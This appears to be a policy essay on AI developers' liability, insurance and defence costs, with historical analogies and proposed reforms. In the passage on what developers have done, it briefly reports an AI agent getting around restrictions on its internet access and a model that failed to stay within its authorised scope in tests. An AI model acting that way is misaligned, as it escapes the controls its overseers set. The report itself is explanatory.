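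This argument is about customers, and Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers. A pizza parlour that poisons its customers will lose business, but one whose drivers hit pedestrians probably won't. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the huge Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. The hospital patient whom Reed killed was not Marlow's customer either, so Marlow's other customers may keep using its chatbot. Without liability, Marlow would have less reason to protect strangers. But a suit by a stranger costs just as much to defend as one by a customer, so the money spent on unfounded suits is still wasted.

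### The companies that stopped supplying implants

The best evidence that defence costs can change what companies sell comes from medical implants. In the 1980s an American company, Vitek, made jaw implants that each contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money.

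DuPont faced 651 suits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. The litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. Although DuPont won every case that went to trial, by the release rule it should never have sold Vitek the polymer.

DuPont responded by refusing to supply manufacturers of any permanent implant, not just jaw implants. It kept supplying most other medical manufacturers. Other companies also left the market, partly because patients were suing suppliers of silicone for breast implants at the same time. In a survey from the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant manufacturers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

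Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on the development of new implants. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how one group changed after an event with how a similar, unexposed group changed over the same period. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants because those products had problems of their own.

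After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices, although the two had followed similar trends before then. Patients' loss of confidence in implants could have explained the fall, so Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. The American companies' implant patents fell even relative to those of their foreign competitors, which suggests that the shortage of materials at least partly caused the decline. The polymer suppliers' own patenting did not fall noticeably, because implants had always been a tiny part of their business.

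An AI developer could easily find itself in DuPont's position. If companies that make hospital software provided 0.1% of Marlow's revenue but led to half of the lawsuits against it, Marlow could forbid the use of its model in hospitals with little loss of revenue. But a start-up that had built its software on the model might have to close. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen, because small companies depend on large suppliers and the harm is hard to predict.

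The comparison has limits. DuPont had no part in designing the implants and had warned buyers that it did not make the polymer for medical use, whereas Marlow's chatbot wrote the code that Reed used. The suppliers also feared losing a case as well as paying to win one, and the study cannot separate the two fears. Patents also do not show whether patients were worse off, since some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more but do not subtract the injuries avoided.

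After Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, implant patenting gradually recovered. This fits the explanation, although Galasso and Luo offer that part of their analysis only as an illustration.

### A safe drug that its maker withdrew

Bendectin was a drug for morning sickness that about a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took at its peak. In the 1970s, reports in medical journals and newspapers linked it to birth defects, and lawyers began advertising for clients. *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that by 1983 the drug's maker, Merrell Dow, faced more than 300 suits. Its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its income from the drug, and it stopped selling Bendectin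 that June.

Bendectin was almost certainly safe. In 1980 an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies, of which 11 found no link with birth defects and two suggested a weak one. Birth defects were as common after Merrell Dow withdrew the drug as before. In its *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), the FDA accepted that the company had acted for reasons other than safety. Merrell Dow had cited bad publicity and the burden of litigation.

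By Merrell Dow's own count, juries had found for it in 13 of 17 trials when a Washington jury awarded a child's family $95 million, according to Pink Sheet's *BENDECTIN $95 MIL. JUDGMENT AGAINST MERRELL DOW IN D.C. FEDERAL COURT*. An appeals court later overturned the award. In 1984 the company had offered $120 million to settle all current and future Bendectin cases, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1985). That was more than nine years' income from the drug, which it no longer sold.

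Merrell Dow's withdrawal of the drug seems to have harmed pregnant women. For every 1,000 live births, American hospitals admitted seven women with severe nausea between 1974 and 1980, and 15 or 16 between 1981 and 1987. The second period began two years before the withdrawal, so it can't explain the whole increase, though some women may have stopped taking the drug earlier because of the publicity. American women then had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name.

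Merrell Dow had insurance, but that didn't keep the drug on the market. The insurers expected to pay for hundreds of lawsuits, so they charged premiums to cover them. A developer that expects many unfounded suits would face the same problem even if every insurer were willing to cover AI.

Bendectin also shows how a popular product can attract unfounded suits by coincidence. Some babies have birth defects whatever their mothers take, so when a quarter of pregnant women use one drug, many of those babies will have been exposed to it. Similarly, suppose one in 10,000 of Marlow's 50 million users seriously injures somebody each year for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If one in 500 of the 5,000 victims sued Marlow because the attacker had used its chatbot, Marlow would face the ten unfounded suits a year in the table.

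However, a user's conversations with a chatbot can show much more about its role in a crime than a Bendectin prescription showed about the drug's role in a birth defect. They may show that the chatbot encouraged the attacker, so the suit may have merit. They may also clear the developer, but its lawyers must first review them. A large AI developer also has far more revenue to pay for its defence than the roughly $13 million a year Merrell Dow earned from Bendectin.

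### Vaccine makers before 1986

In 1976 the American government planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but vaccine makers' insurers would not cover the campaign. According to Kitch's *Vaccines and Product Liability*, the makers refused to supply the vaccine without protection from a court decision that had made them liable for failing to warn patients. Congress agreed that people who suffered side effects would sue the government rather than the makers, although the government could recover the money from a negligent maker.

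About 45 million people had the vaccine, and more than 4,000 filed claims. Researchers linked the vaccine to fewer than 250 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease that can cause paralysis. Most of the claims were therefore probably for illnesses the vaccine had not caused. The government paid more than $72 million on about 750 claims, partly because it compensated anyone who developed the syndrome within ten weeks of vaccination. As the makers had expected, there were many claims, and many of them were weak.

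Kitch criticizes vaccine liability and discloses that his father and brother belonged to a law firm that defended one of the makers. But other evidence points the same way. A committee of the National Academies found in 1985 that the courts had left manufacturers "apprehensive and uncertain" about how much they might owe. Kitch describes two verdicts from 1984. One was for about $1.1 million over a whooping cough vaccine. In the other, a jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, over a polio vaccine that the government recommended.

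Liability made the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus about twenty times as expensive but no safer, according to Polinsky and Shavell, and more than a million preschool children went without it. Legal expenses came to about five dollars for every dollar of compensation.

A 1986 federal law protected vaccine makers from liability for unavoidable side effects and created a fund for victims, financed by a tax on each dose, as the U.S. Supreme Court has explained. One maker, Lederle, later reported that it had cut its price from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41 because fewer people were suing. But the new tax of $4.56 a dose offset most of that cut, so buyers paid only 13% less than before, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

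Like open-weight models, vaccines benefit many people who never pay the developer. A vaccinated child protects her classmates, and Finch's model might help thousands of people who download it for free. In both cases, the maker may abandon a product worth far more to the public than to the maker. But regulators had approved the vaccines, doctors recommended them, and the makers could not prevent every side effect. In the United States, a chatbot generally does not need a regulator's approval before release, and Marlow could have fixed the flaw that its testers found. Almost all the people harmed by vaccines had taken the vaccine themselves, whereas Reed killed a stranger.

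### Evidence that liability can encourage research

Liability can encourage product innovation as well as discourage it. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs tended to spend more on research. Average liability costs were associated with a 15% increase in research spending as a share of sales. A company that has to pay for injuries has a reason to develop safer products. At very high levels of liability, however, the effect was negative.

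The study compared different companies at one time, so it can't prove that liability caused the extra research. Companies that invent more products may just attract more lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo found a similar link in an earlier study using changes in state law. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, companies there patented fewer medical devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy devices that made treatment safer.

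In the release model, legal costs equal 35% of Marlow's expected profit and 125% of Finch's. If AI followed the pattern of manufacturing, liability might encourage Marlow to spend more on safety research while driving Finch out of the market. That is a guess, because the manufacturers in the study were large companies and none gave its products away.

The effect may also be limited to the kind of product that people sue over. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical device companies with the new products they introduced. Companies that were sued introduced fewer products, and so did competitors selling the same type of device. But Galasso and Luo found no such decline for other types of device, and the companies did not patent less. If AI developers respond the same way, many lawsuits over companion chatbots would make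 them cautious about those products, but they would go on developing new models.

Courts may also be harsher on new risks than on familiar ones, according to *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A chatbot that gave distressed people better advice than they would otherwise find online could still harm a few of them in a way that no website had before. Those few could sue, while the people it had helped would go unnoticed. If juries were harsh in such cases, developers might withhold the chatbot even though it made people safer overall.

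### What AI developers have done

There is little direct evidence that legal costs have changed AI releases. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) predicts that lawsuits will strongly affect who develops AI and how, but it gives no example of a developer withholding a model because of lawsuits.

The age restriction that Character Technologies announced in October 2025 is probably the best candidate for a restriction of this kind. After several families had sued it over harm to children, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports, questions from regulators and advice from safety experts. The lawsuits may well have influenced it too, but it did not cite the cost of defending them. It kept its service open to adults, much as DuPont kept selling polymers for most purposes.

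Google restricted one of its open-weight models, Gemma, the following month. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma defamed her by inventing an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, and explained that it had never intended Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still use the model in other ways. Fear of defamation suits would explain the decision equally well, but Google did not give that reason.

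In 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming open-weight model in the European Union because regulation there was too unpredictable. This is a clear case of a developer withholding a model for legal reasons, but the reason was regulation rather than the cost of defending lawsuits. In the same year, Meta and other opponents of a proposed AI safety law in California warned that making developers liable for what other people did with their models would discourage open-weight releases. They made this prediction while lobbying against the bill, and it was never tested because the governor vetoed the bill.

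OpenAI has attributed its recent pauses to safety and security. It paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Releasing such a model would also increase the damages OpenAI might owe, so safety and legal risk are hard to separate. But neither explanation suggests that OpenAI was worried about paying to defend unfounded claims.

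The release of GPT-6 Astra suggests that uninsured defence costs don't stop a rich laboratory from releasing models. OpenAI began releasing it the day after the second wave of Tumbler Ridge suits. The release rule predicts this for a company with so much cash and revenue. But the suits concerned an older model, and OpenAI would have had to defend them whether or not it released the new one.

The decisions that matter most would probably leave no public record. A start-up like Finch has no reason to announce that it decided not to release a model, and it may never build the model if it can't get insurance or investment. A large company that is telling a court its chatbot is safe will not want to say publicly that it restricted the chatbot because of lawsuits.

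Researchers could look for the effect by comparing developers whose insurance renews at different times. Some will lose cover to the new AI exclusions months before others because their policies renew earlier. If small developers that lost cover early released fewer models than similar developers that still had it, the loss of cover would be the likely cause. The study would need private information about policies, and there may be too few small developers for a reliable answer.

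### When deterrence is desirable

A fall in releases is not always a loss, because some releases should not happen. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a draft report about regulating advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that developers will do too little about risks to other people unless they have to pay for the harm. The patient in the hospital, unlike a customer, cannot negotiate with Marlow over who bears a risk.

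They accept that too many lawsuits could be a problem in some fields, especially those like healthcare, where people often get worse even when everybody has been careful. They worry least about harms that are rare and easy to recognise, such as catastrophes. An attack on a hospital with code from Marlow's chatbot is close to that kind of harm. Violence by a user who had only talked to the chatbot about his anger is more like the healthcare cases, because some of Marlow's 50 million users would become violent anyway.

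Developers also don't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose Marlow's chatbot causes $60 million of harm on average, but Marlow expects to pay only the $20 million in the table, because many victims never sue or cannot prove that the chatbot harmed them. The $50 million Marlow spends on unfounded suits brings its total costs to $70 million, which is close to the harm it causes. One could argue that the unfounded suits make up for the valid claims that are never brought or cannot be proved.

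Defence costs give Marlow no financial reason to be careful if the suits arrive whether or not its chatbot is safe. Suppose a $15 million safety programme would halve the harm, saving victims $30 million but saving Marlow only $10 million in damages. Marlow would not pay for the programme, and $50 million in defence costs would not change that if it owed them either way. If Marlow had to pay for all the harm it caused, the programme would save it $30 million, and it would spend the $15 million. The programme might also pay for itself if courts dismissed two of the ten unfounded suits early because of Marlow's good safety record, saving it nearly $10 million on top of the $10 million in damages.

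A small open-weight developer can be too cautious or too willing to release a model. Suppose Finch's model would be worth $30 million to people who download it free and would cause $5 million of harm. The public would be better off if Finch released it, but the fear of a $5 million legal bill might prevent that. Suppose instead that the model would also help people make biological weapons, raising the expected harm to $100 million. The public would be better off without it, but Finch could never pay more than a small part of the damages, so liability for the harm itself would deter it much less than it should. Uninsured defence costs might stop both releases. An insurer that tested the models first could cover Finch for the safer one and refuse to cover the other.

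## Proposed reforms and whom they would protect

A legislature that wanted to change who pays after an attack like Reed's might aim to make third-party misuse insurable, get somebody to pay for the defence of unfounded claims, and leave executives a reason to delay a launch when their testers warn of a danger. These aims conflict. For example, California could make many more claims insurable by repealing section 533, but insurers could then also pay for a knowing release, which would give executives less reason to delay.

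Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported in October 2026 that the competing federal proposals were unlikely to advance soon, and that some people in government and industry oppose shielding developers because the threat of liability makes developers manage risks. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Relying on existing law would leave developers with the uncertain insurance cover they have now. Most of the detailed proposals come from state legislators and academics.

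### Shields for developers that were not reckless

The simplest way to protect developers is to abolish some of their liability. In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill to do this, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results.

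The bill defines critical harm narrowly, as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Reed killed one patient, so the bill would not protect Marlow. Even if Reed had killed 100 people, Marlow might not qualify, because Reed directed the attack himself. The shield would also not apply to the suits over Tumbler Ridge or Florida State University.

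For the disasters it covers, the shield would remove the claims that are easiest to insure. Suppose Marlow expects to owe an average of $10 million a year for such disasters, $8 million for negligence and $2 million for recklessness or worse. The shield would cut its expected liability to $2 million. But an insurer could lawfully have covered the $8 million, and it would dispute much of the remaining $2 million. In California, Marlow might still be able to insure the compensation it owed for recklessness, but not punitive damages. The victims of its negligence would get nothing from Marlow or its insurer.

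The shield could also make it harder for Marlow to get a defence. Under the Gray decision, a California insurer must defend a customer accused of deliberate wrongdoing if the jury might find only carelessness. Gray would not help Marlow if carelessness no longer created liability. Plaintiffs would have to allege recklessness or intent to get past the shield, so even a blameless developer would face the kind of complaint insurers cite when they refuse to defend. Marlow would have a stronger claim to a defence if the plaintiffs also alleged that it had broken its own safety protocol, because it would then lose the shield and could again be liable for carelessness.

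OpenAI supported SB3444. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. That exaggerates, since the bill doesn't change liability for smaller harms and still somewhat deters a reckless launch. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote. Illinois instead adopted a law requiring independent safety audits and incident reports, which the governor signed on 6 July, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Before the signing, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* noted that the audit bill gave victims no right to sue under it.

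An Ohio bill, HB 628, would protect developers more. CSIS explains that the state would license private organisations to check AI systems, and courts would presume that a developer was not liable for the kinds of harm covered by a checker's approval. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the checker, or hidden a serious risk discovered later. If Marlow had shown its testers' report to the checker and passed anyway, the family might lose even if the launch was reckless. The little remaining liability would be for deliberate wrongs and deceit, and almost none of it would be insurable in California. But courts might dismiss unfounded suits earlier, which would save Marlow money on its defence.

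The Ohio bill was still in committee in early August. Connecticut has enacted a milder version that allows the state to license up to five checkers from July 2027. Their approval will count as evidence in a civil suit but will not bar one, which leaves negligence claims, and the insurance for them, largely intact. CSIS favours this approach, though its research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

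AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance. It objects that a checker hired by the developer loses nothing when it approves a dangerous model, whereas an insurer would have to pay the claims.

### Borrowing from nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also proposes compulsory insurance, and would model the rest of the law on nuclear power law. The scheme would apply only to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited.

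Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Under exclusive liability, they could claim only from the developer, and not from a company that had built hospital software on its model. Exclusive liability would reduce the amount that insurers have to keep in reserve. If victims could sue any of four companies for the same $2 billion loss, the companies' insurers might have to prepare for a total of $8 billion in claims. If only the developer were liable, its insurers would prepare for $2 billion.

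Trout would cap a developer's liability well above what it could pay itself and require it to insure up to the cap. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so the cap is less of a concession to the industry than it may seem. He thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

He would make the insurance compulsory partly because of the winner's curse. The developers that move fastest are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, and they are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. A compulsory premium would make them pay for the risk in advance, at a price someone else sets.

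Strict liability would simplify Marlow's defence, because its lawyers would no longer need experts to show that its testing was reasonable. They could still argue that the chatbot had not caused the disaster. There would also be fewer unfounded claims, but partly because Marlow would lose claims that it can defeat today by showing it was careful.

The wilful-act bar could still apply under strict liability, because section 533 depends on how the insured behaved, not on what the victim had to prove. In the J. C. Penney case, the family won on a negligence claim, but the insurer avoided paying by showing that the act was inherently harmful. Likewise, if the victims of a disaster won under strict liability, Marlow's insurer could then produce the testers' report and refuse to pay. The victims would not have to prove what the executives knew, but Marlow might have to fight over it with its insurer.

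Legislators could prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay the victims in any event. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty covering much of western Europe, a reactor's operator is liable even for damage caused by an outside saboteur, but it can recover the money from the person who intended the damage. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay for harm a terrorist caused with its model and give it a claim against the terrorist, although that claim would usually be worthless.

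### Insurance that pays the victim first

Compulsory motor insurance deals with deliberate harm more often than nuclear insurance does. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), a van driver injured a security guard by driving off while the guard was trying to question him. The English Court of Appeal held that compulsory insurance had to protect the guard even though the driver had acted deliberately. The driver was uninsured, so a fund run by the motor insurers had to pay. In Germany, a motor insurer does not have to pay for intentional harm, but the victim can claim from a similar fund.

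A law could require an AI developer's insurer to pay the victim, then let the insurer recover the money from a developer that acted wilfully. Suppose the developer Finch has $3 million and a $10 million policy. Somebody uses its model to help kill a patient, the family wins $8 million in compensation, and a court finds that Finch acted wilfully. The table excludes legal costs and the retention.

| Rule | Family receives | Finch pays | Insurer loses |
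|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer owes nothing, as under section 533 | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing |
| The insurer pays and cannot recover | $8 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| The insurer pays, then recovers what it can | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |

If the insurer recovers what it can from Finch, Finch loses as much as it would without insurance, so the deterrent remains and the family is still compensated. The insurer's other customers would cover, through their premiums, the $5 million that the insurer could not recover. This is the usual objection to insuring deliberate harm, but it is weaker when the developer is rich enough for the insurer to recover the whole sum.

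This rule would also give the insurer its own reason to hire good lawyers and defeat an unfounded claim, because it would have to pay the family regardless of what Finch knew. An insurer that might escape liability by proving that Finch acted wilfully gains little from defending Finch well. The legislature should still put the duty to defend in the statute, because an insurer facing a $1 million claim wouldn't willingly spend $5 million fighting it.

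*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry fund for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the largest. A mandate works only if insurers are willing to sell coverage. CSIS notes that Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927 and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, but motor insurers could learn from millions of crashes. If no insurer would cover an open-weight model, a law requiring insurance would prevent Finch from releasing it. That might be desirable if the model could help people make biological weapons, but not if it was harmless and insurers did not understand it.

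### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope that insurers will make developers more careful. In his later work, Trout asks when insurers' efforts to do this outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Suppose Finch's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a $200,000 safety programme would halve that chance. Without insurance, Finch can lose only its $3 million, so the risk costs it an average of $30,000 a year. The programme would save it only $15,000 of that, so Finch would not pay for it. If Finch had to insure the full $100 million at a price equal to the average loss, the programme would cut its premium from $1 million to $500,000, saving more than the programme costs. But if the insurer could not tell whether Finch had the programme, it would charge the same premium either way, and Finch would again not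 pay for it.

Trout (2026) concludes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can do the most good with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, since market pressure already discourages smaller risks and injuries to customers. He therefore opposes a broad requirement with low limits and prefers a narrow one that makes a few large developers insure against catastrophes. He would not let them satisfy it with a pure captive, which would put only the developer's own money at stake. Trout's employer would profit from such a rule, but he says in the paper that he finished the research before joining the company.

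The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. CSIS gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In one, insurers' requirements largely determined companies' security practices for years. In the other, the market matured without a reliable way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but not control it. Both may be partly true. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. An insurer can check that with a questionnaire, but it can't as easily judge whether a company's engineers are competent.

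The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who studied that record, doubt that insurers will regulate AI well. They think governments should require companies to report incidents in a standard form instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. CSIS likewise proposes a federal database, with voluntary, anonymous reports for routine failures and compulsory reports for severe ones. Aviation has had a voluntary, confidential reporting system since 1976. A database would help insurers price the risk of misuse, but Marlow's lawyers would want to know whether a plaintiff could obtain the reports. CSIS suggests that Congress protect the reports.

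Some AI insurers already check more than cyber insurers did. Trout's employer insures only companies that pass an audit of their AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. An insurer can more easily demand this from a start-up that needs the audit certificate to win customers than from OpenAI, which could go without the coverage and pay its own claims.

Trout proposes solving that problem with a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) argues that a mutual for the leading developers would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research, because each member would lose money if another caused a disaster. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. They also point out that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation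 of what went wrong.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that insurers can help deter companies from ignoring testers' reports. According to Trout's 2024 paper, a mutual owned by American nuclear utilities requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When managers at one utility ignored warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

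But many of those utilities had local monopolies, so they had little to lose by letting rivals inspect their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show each other unreleased models. A mutual with few members also spreads risk badly. If it had five members and one caused a $20 billion loss, each would owe $4 billion. A mutual is still an insurer, so California's section 533 would stop it from paying for a member's wilful act.

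A proposal described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) might avoid that last difficulty. If a developer could not pay in full for a disaster, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest, which would give them a reason to monitor each other and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Suppose Marlow knowingly released a dangerous model, owed $3 billion and had only $1 billion. Four rivals sharing the remainder equally would owe $500 million each. Because the rivals did nothing wilful, the wilful-act bar should not stop them from insuring their shares. The scheme would pay victims of a knowing release without insuring the company responsible for it. Careful developers would understandably resent paying for a reckless competitor.

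### Punitive damages for harms nobody could pay for

None of this works for a disaster so large that no developer, insurer or group of rivals could pay for it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages over smaller accidents that could have become uninsurable catastrophes. Developers would then have to pay in advance for a risk they could never pay for afterwards.

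Suppose Marlow's model has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $10 million a year. Marlow can lose at most the $1 billion it has, so its own average cost is only $10,000 a year. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance each year of causing a small outbreak that does $50 million of damage. If a court added $200 million in punitive damages whenever that happened, Marlow would expect to pay an extra $10 million a year, the same as the pandemic's average cost to the world.

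Weil would not require proof that the developer acted maliciously or recklessly. That would be a large change, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for such conduct. The award would also be difficult to calculate, because nobody knows the chance of the pandemic. If it were one in a million, the right award would be $20 million instead of $200 million. The US Supreme Court also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and has said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be constitutional.

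In California, Marlow would have to pay the $200 million itself, because the state does not let insurers cover punitive damages. Marlow has $1 billion, so its executives would feel the whole cost, which might be what Weil's argument requires. Finch would go bankrupt after paying $3 million, so the award would hardly affect its decisions. Insurance could solve this, because an insurer would add about $10 million a year to Finch's premium for the risk of the punitive award, and Finch could not then afford to release the model.

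California's insurance ban exists to punish wrongdoers, but damages that a court awards without finding wrongdoing are closer to a price than a punishment. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal could reasonably allow or even require companies to insure against these awards, while keeping the ban for malicious conduct. If the awards remained uninsurable, requiring small developers to carry insurance would do little to make them pay for the largest risks.

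The proposal would make unfounded claims more expensive to defend against. A plaintiff with a weak case about a small outbreak could ask for $250 million instead of $50 million, and Marlow would spend more on lawyers to defeat it.

### Backstops, bonds and compensation funds

Some people in the industry want the government to pay for the largest losses, according to Hindustan Times. The government already pays part of insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The programme shows that the government can support insurance even when the losses come from a third party's deliberate crime. The programme does not pay for punitive damages.

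CSIS prefers the nuclear system, in which each operator carries its own insurance, the whole industry contributes after a large accident, and the government pays last. It reports that Trout and colleagues sketched an AI version with a first layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, the government would have to cover about $9.5 billion of a $30 billion disaster. The industry would lose its own money first, so it would still have a reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues think the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

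The law would have to define which disasters qualify. CSIS recommends specifying a category of "foundation model failure" in advance. That category could unintentionally exclude misuse, because a model that gave a terrorist correct instructions did not fail in the ordinary sense. Disputes over such definitions can be expensive. In 2017 a cyberattack called NotPetya damaged the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. The parties fought over about $1.4 billion and settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

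The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about AI insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will probably develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government backstop will never pay and will cost nothing. But developers might still take more risks because they expected the government to pay. A cheaper first step would be to estimate the possible losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests the same exercise for severe AI risks.

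Private investors could provide some of the money through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes. Investors might put $500 million into a separate account for three years in return for high interest. If a specified disaster happened, they would lose the money, which would go to the developer or the victims. The article argues that the bonds could also push developers to adopt stricter safety standards, presumably because investors would demand higher interest from a careless company.

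A bond can pay when a measurable event occurs, such as 100 deaths in an attack using the model, so nobody has to decide whether the developer was negligent. Investors would still refuse to pay for a disaster the developer caused on purpose, and courts might not force them to. A bond with a 100-death threshold would pay nothing after a single murder, and it would cover legal fees only if its terms included them.

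A compensation fund could help the victims of smaller attacks. After 11 September, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and created a public fund for the victims. The fund paid about $7 billion, and 97% of the families of the dead accepted its money and gave up the right to sue the airlines. Much as with Reed and Marlow, the hijackers acted deliberately and the airlines were accused of failing to stop them.

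Developers could pay for a similar fund through a levy of $1 a year per user. Marlow, with 50 million users, would contribute $50 million a year, enough to pay six families $8 million each. If families who accepted the money could not sue, Marlow would face fewer unfounded suits and spend less on its defence. But it would pay the same levy whether or not its executives listened to their testers. To keep a deterrent, the fund would need the power to recover the money from a developer that had knowingly released a dangerous model. Its administrators would also have to decide which crimes a chatbot had helped to cause, which is much less obvious than who died in a plane crash.

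### Paying for the defence

Most of these reforms reduce defence costs only indirectly. A narrower change would insure the defence even where the damages cannot be insured. Directors-and-officers policies already do something close to this, because the insurer usually keeps paying a director's lawyers until a final judgment of fraud. A general liability policy could use similar wording. Marlow's insurer would then pay for the company's defence against the family's suit, but if a court finally decided that Marlow's executives had acted wilfully, the insurer could stop paying and ask for the money back.

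If the jury found that Marlow had neither known of any danger nor been careless, the insurer would pay the $5 million that Marlow now risks paying itself. If the jury found that Marlow had deliberately done wrong, Marlow would owe the damages and might have to repay its lawyers' fees. The deterrent against a knowing release would be almost as strong as before, but it would be weaker for a company like Finch, which could spend the insurer's money on a hopeless defence and then be unable to repay it.

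Insurers should find defence costs easier to price than damages, because a suit over one death costs a fairly predictable amount to defend. A cap on total defence costs would protect them if thousands of people sued. State regulators could encourage insurers to offer this cover, and could also reject AI exclusions that remove the defence because of an accusation alone. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so, as CSIS points out, a plaintiff's lawyer could end a restaurant's cover by mentioning AI in the complaint. Rejecting that wording would help the restaurant more than Marlow, whose chatbot is undoubtedly AI. Section 533.5 forbids insurers to pay for the defence of suits by California's prosecutors that seek penalties, so only the legislature could help with those.

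The other approach is to make plaintiffs who lose pay the defendant's legal fees. Florida tried a version of this for medical malpractice suits between 1980 and 1985, requiring whichever side lost to pay the other's fees. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims, but that the claims that were litigated cost more to defend, apparently because both sides had more to lose. Doctors had supported the law but turned against it. They often could not collect from patients who lost, and had to pay large legal fees for patients who won.

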